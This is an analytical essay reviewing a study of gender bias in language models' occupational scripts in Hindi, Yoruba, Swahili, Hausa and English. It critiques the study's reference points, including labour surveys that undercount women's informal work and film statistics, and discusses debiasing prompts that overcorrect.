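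The Indian results are much less certain because each group contains only about six jobs. The correlation is 0.89 for formal jobs, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.99, and −0.01 for informal jobs, with an interval of roughly −0.8 to 0.8. The difference between the two correlations falls just short of significance. Kazemi and colleagues attribute this difference to official surveys, which they say miss many women in informal work. The correlations alone could not establish that explanation, but independent evidence supports it.

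### Work that labour surveys miss

Interviewers for India's Periodic Labour Force Survey establish whether a person is employed before asking what kind of work they do. According to an article in The India Forum, households see many women primarily as home-makers, so their other work may come to light only if the interviewer asks about specific activities. A woman who sells vegetables for two hours a day and spends the rest of it on housework can be recorded as not employed at the first question.

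*What did they say?* (2024), a working paper on measuring employment, describes women's work in countries like India as fragmented, largely informal and often based at home, which makes it hard to decide whether it counts as employment. *Official Data and Women's Employment in India* points to two decades of village studies that recorded how people spent their time and found work that the large surveys had missed. According to Choudhuri and Desai, the Indian government acknowledged in its Economic Survey for 2022–23 that official statistics may not capture women's work adequately, partly because one category combines productive activities with unpaid housework.

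A labour survey that misses more women than men can distort a bias score. In an invented example, 60 women and 40 men in a district grow food for sale, but the survey records only 30 of the women and 36 of the men. Women's official share of these workers is then 45%. If a model correctly puts the share at 60%, a researcher who relies on the official figure will report that the model overstates it by 15 points.

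The under-count may not be the whole explanation. Kazemi and colleagues recruited through Facebook advertisements and acknowledge that their respondents were younger, more urban and better educated than the population. Such people may know who works as a doctor but have only a vague idea of who grows food for their own household. The wording of the roles is a less likely explanation, since American answers about the same informal jobs matched the statistics at 0.94. It is also convenient to count agreement with official figures as evidence for the survey and disagreement as evidence against the figures. The outside evidence makes that reasonable here, but it doesn't show how many women the official figures miss in any particular occupation.

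Official figures are still a fair reference point for formal jobs, or in countries where most work is formal. Touileb and colleagues, for example, used them only for European countries and the United States. The problem is large elsewhere. Gardner, Walsh and Frosch estimate in *Engendering informality statistics gaps and opportunities* that informal work made up more than 60% of all employment worldwide in 2018.

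Domestic activities have no workforce share. Kazemi and colleagues compared eight of their results for these activities with polls and household surveys, and found a correlation of 0.94.

### Asking a model and having it write

The researchers then used the same 22 roles to test five general-purpose models (GPT-5.1, three Llama models and Mistral Small) and three models adapted to Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian languages. In the direct test, they asked who typically does a job in, for example, Kenyan communities, and GPT-4o mini converted the answer to the survey's scale. In the media test, they asked for texts such as a script for a short video about an Indian person working as a doctor. GPT-4o mini then scored the protagonist −2 for a man, +2 for a woman and 0 if the gender was unclear.

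The general-purpose models' direct answers had an average correlation of 0.81 with the local survey. In the media test, the correlation fell by about 0.23 across all eight models. The average score moved 0.72 points towards men (95% interval 0.34 to 1.10), equivalent to 18 percentage points on a four-point scale.

The shift of 0.72 is probably somewhat high, and half a point is a safer figure. The shift was between 0.42 and 0.58 when other programs scored the direct answers. It was 0.54, and only marginally significant, when the direct answers were reduced to the same three values as the protagonists.

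Six of the eight models shifted significantly towards men, from 0.52 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.09 for the oldest Llama. UlizaLlama3, the Kenyan model, shifted 0.26 points towards women, although that result is borderline. Its developers trained it on conversations mainly with pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with the same base architecture, shifted 0.75 points towards men. The text used in post-training therefore seems to matter, but the two models also wrote in different languages.

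The largest shift was for cooks, who were 16% male in the general-purpose models' direct answers and 79% male in their scripts. This is also the only role with a known translation error, in which the Yoruba version confused "cook" with "police officer". The study refers readers to its limitations section for the treatment of the affected data, but that section does not mention the error. The effect must be small, since only about one in seven scripts was in Yoruba. Even if every Yoruba "cook" was a man, the scripts in the other languages would still show a shift of about 60 percentage points.

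A more serious problem is that a term can change meaning between sources. When a person or a model is asked who cooks, the answer may reflect home cooking, whereas a film about someone who cooks for a living is likely to be about a chef, and most American chefs are men.

### Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili against English

The male share in the next table is the average score converted to a percentage, where −2 is 100% male, 0 is 50% and +2 is 0%.

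| Country and language | Male share, direct answers | Male share, scripts | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% | −1.36 |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% | −1.27 |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% | −0.64 |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% | −0.44 |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% | −0.39 |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% | −0.37 |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% | −0.30 |
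| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% | −0.23 |

The shifts are clearly significant in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili, but not in English outside the United States. Kazemi and colleagues also made the more important comparison, between each local language and English in the same country. Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili differed from English, but Hausa did not. A developer who tested a model for India only in English would have found very little shift.

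The figure for English scripts is 51.3% in all four rows. With 5,500 scripts per nationality, identical results would be very unlikely by chance, so the researchers probably used one pooled figure. If so, the English rows differ only in the direct answers, and the table can't show whether "an Indian person" and "an American person" lead to different protagonists in English.

The overall shift of 0.72 probably also excludes the English scripts. It is based on 37,707 responses, but the table's rows add up to 59,707, and the difference is exactly the number of English scripts. The study's average male share for scripts, 66%, is also close to the 67% average of the four local-language rows and well above the 59% average of all eight. If the English scripts are excluded, the 0.72 describes the local languages, not models in general.

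The local-language direct questions were mostly in English, with only the name of the role in Hindi or Yoruba, while the script prompts were entirely in the local language. The shift between the two therefore mixes a change of task with a change of language. Comparing scripts with scripts avoids this problem, and the contrast between 84% in Hindi and 51% in English is just as striking.

Grammar may explain some of that contrast. Hindi verbs agree with nouns in gender, and the word for "person" in the printed Hindi prompt is masculine, so the prompt contains a masculine verb form even though it mentions no man. French job titles caused a similar problem for masked models. Yoruba and Swahili have no gender agreement and use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so grammar can't explain the male lean in those languages. The lack of gender marking does make the protagonist's gender harder to establish.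 The two people who checked GPT-4o mini's labels read English translations, so a translator who wrote "he" for a Yoruba doctor of unstated gender would have misled them.

Hausa may show no effect only because of how the prompt was worded. The printed Hausa example asks for a video in which "some Nigerians" work as doctors, while the examples in the other languages ask for one person. A script about several doctors has no single protagonist, so it scores 0 and pulls the male share towards 50%, which is where the Hausa result fell.

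Other work supports a male lean in South Asian languages. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) studied GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models and found that 70 of 93 Urdu stories had a male protagonist and 19 a female one, although the prompts did not mention gender. The script can also affect the results. In *'Since Lawyers are Males..'* (2024), 46% of GPT-4o's answers to questions about occupations were unbiased when the Hindi was in Latin letters, but only 18.75% were when it was in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the language was the same in both cases, so grammar alone is a less convincing explanation for the male lean.

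### Protagonists without a gender

Scoring an unclear gender as 0 affects the results more than the study suggests. Both human checkers named a gender in only 71 of 160 sampled scripts. Kazemi and colleagues found almost the same shift after excluding scripts that had no single protagonist, but this removed only 1,444 responses. Scripts with one protagonist of unstated gender apparently stayed in and were still scored as 0.

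Zeros pull every role's score towards the middle. The direct answers averaged 0.24 on the female side, so a model that never revealed a protagonist's gender would appear to have moved 0.24 points towards men, even though none of its protagonists were identified as male. This could account for much of the small shift in English. Zeros may also help to explain why seven roles, including legislator, doctor and engineer, moved towards women. The researchers' explanation is that these roles were already so male that they had no room to move further, but that explains only why they didn't shift towards men, not why they shifted towards women.

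This objection does not weaken the Hindi result, because zeros can only bring the male share closer to 50%. Among Hindi protagonists with a clear gender, the share of men must therefore have been at least 84%.

### Film and television as a reference point

Because the models were writing scripts, Kazemi and colleagues also compared the output with existing films and television. They took a ratio of about three men to one woman, or 75% male, from a review of earlier research. The models' direct answers averaged 44% male and their scripts 66%, and the researchers conclude that the scripts converge with the bias of human-made media.

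This reference point is less stable than a workforce share. Their sources include a study of 120 popular films, which they date to 2024. USC Today reported the study in 2014, in *Gender stereotypes persist in films on a worldwide scale*, and the films date from 2010 to 2013. The study, *Gender Bias Without Borders* by Smith, Choueiti and Pieper, found that 77.5% of characters with a job were men. It covered India and the United States but not Kenya or Nigeria, and some of its figures for single occupations are based on very few characters. For example, only one of the 17 professors (5.9%) was a woman.

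The share of jobs held by female characters also differs by medium. Smith, Choueiti and colleagues found in *Gender Roles & Occupations* that they held 20.3% of the jobs in American family films but 34.4% of those in prime-time television.

The choice of year also affects the comparison. Lauzen (2026), in *It's a Man's (Celluloid) World*, counted protagonists in the most successful American films. In 2024, 42% of films had a sole male protagonist and 42% had a sole female one, so half of sole protagonists were male. In 2025, the figures were 53% and 29%, which made 65% of sole protagonists male. A model whose scripts are 66% male would therefore exceed the 2024 share by 16 points but be within a point of the 2025 share. The male share of all speaking characters was steadier, at 63% in 2024 and 62% in 2025.

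The models' Hindi scripts closely match Indian films in their share of men. Men were 83.6% of employed characters in the 2019 Hindi box-office hits that the Tata Institute of Social Sciences (TISS) analysed, and 84.4% in the Indian films from 2010 to 2013, the same figure as in the scripts. The exact agreement must be a coincidence, since there were few films and nearly half of the 22 roles in the scripts were domestic activities rather than jobs.

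Errors in labour statistics also carry over to other comparisons, such as those with films. In Indian films, women were 15.6% of working characters, while by the official figures of the time they were 25.3% of the workforce. This was the smallest gap of the 11 countries studied. If the official figures missed many working women, the true gap was larger.

Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models reflect the media in their training data. They did not test this, and the English results do not fit it well. American films are also mostly about men, and English-language media presumably make up a large part of the training data, yet the English scripts were nearly balanced. Post-training could explain the difference if it raises the share of women in English, where the OLMo studies observed that effect, but much less in Hindi or Yoruba.

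### Instructions that overcorrect

Kazemi and colleagues tried three instructions to reduce the male lean: to give balanced representation, not to default to a male protagonist, and to match the people who do the job in the country named.

The request for balance and the warning against male protagonists pushed every model except UlizaLlama3 past the survey's answers and towards women. GPT-5.1's correlation with the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the request for balance and to −0.09 with the warning. The request for realism did not cause an overshoot, but it raised no model's correlation by more than 0.01. There was no control with an unrelated instruction, so some of the change might have come from adding any sentence at all.

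Correlation with the survey is an odd measure of how well a model follows a request for balance. A model that followed it perfectly would give every role to women and men equally often, like model C in the five-job example, and would no longer track the survey. A correlation near zero could therefore mean success. GPT-5.1's correlation of −0.22 is a clearer sign of overcorrection, because it means that the model tended to reverse the usual associations. Kazemi and colleagues leave it to deployers, policymakers and the communities affected to decide whether a model should match local beliefs or give balanced results.

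### Male scripts and female stories

The male lean in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili does not contradict the finding that chat models invent too many women, because the studies behind that finding did not test those languages. The English results are harder to reconcile, since women were a clear majority of the main characters in Chen and colleagues' stories, while protagonists in Kazemi and colleagues' English scripts were counted as 51.3% male. Protagonists of unclear gender can't explain the male lean in those scripts, because each counts as half male and the total can exceed 50% only if men outnumber women.

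Differences between the models don't convincingly explain the conflicting results either. Llama models overrepresented women in Chen and colleagues' stories and in Mickel and colleagues' biographies, but two of the three Llama models here had the largest shifts towards men. However, the Llama models here were different sizes and versions from those in the other two studies, and the shifts may come mostly from the local languages.

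The prompts seem more important. The main characters in Chen and colleagues' stories had names, which usually indicate gender. Kazemi and colleagues asked for films, videos, podcasts and images, which have their own conventions, and named a nationality each time. Their 22 roles also included household tasks and two kinds of farmer. They themselves point to the role, nationality and language in the prompt, and to the difference between inferring gender from names and from pronouns.

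The same output can appear biased in opposite directions depending on the reference point. Women are 47% of the American workforce, but the models' direct answers about the 22 roles averaged 56% female. Scripts in which half of the protagonists were women would therefore have too many women compared with the workforce and too few compared with the models' answers.
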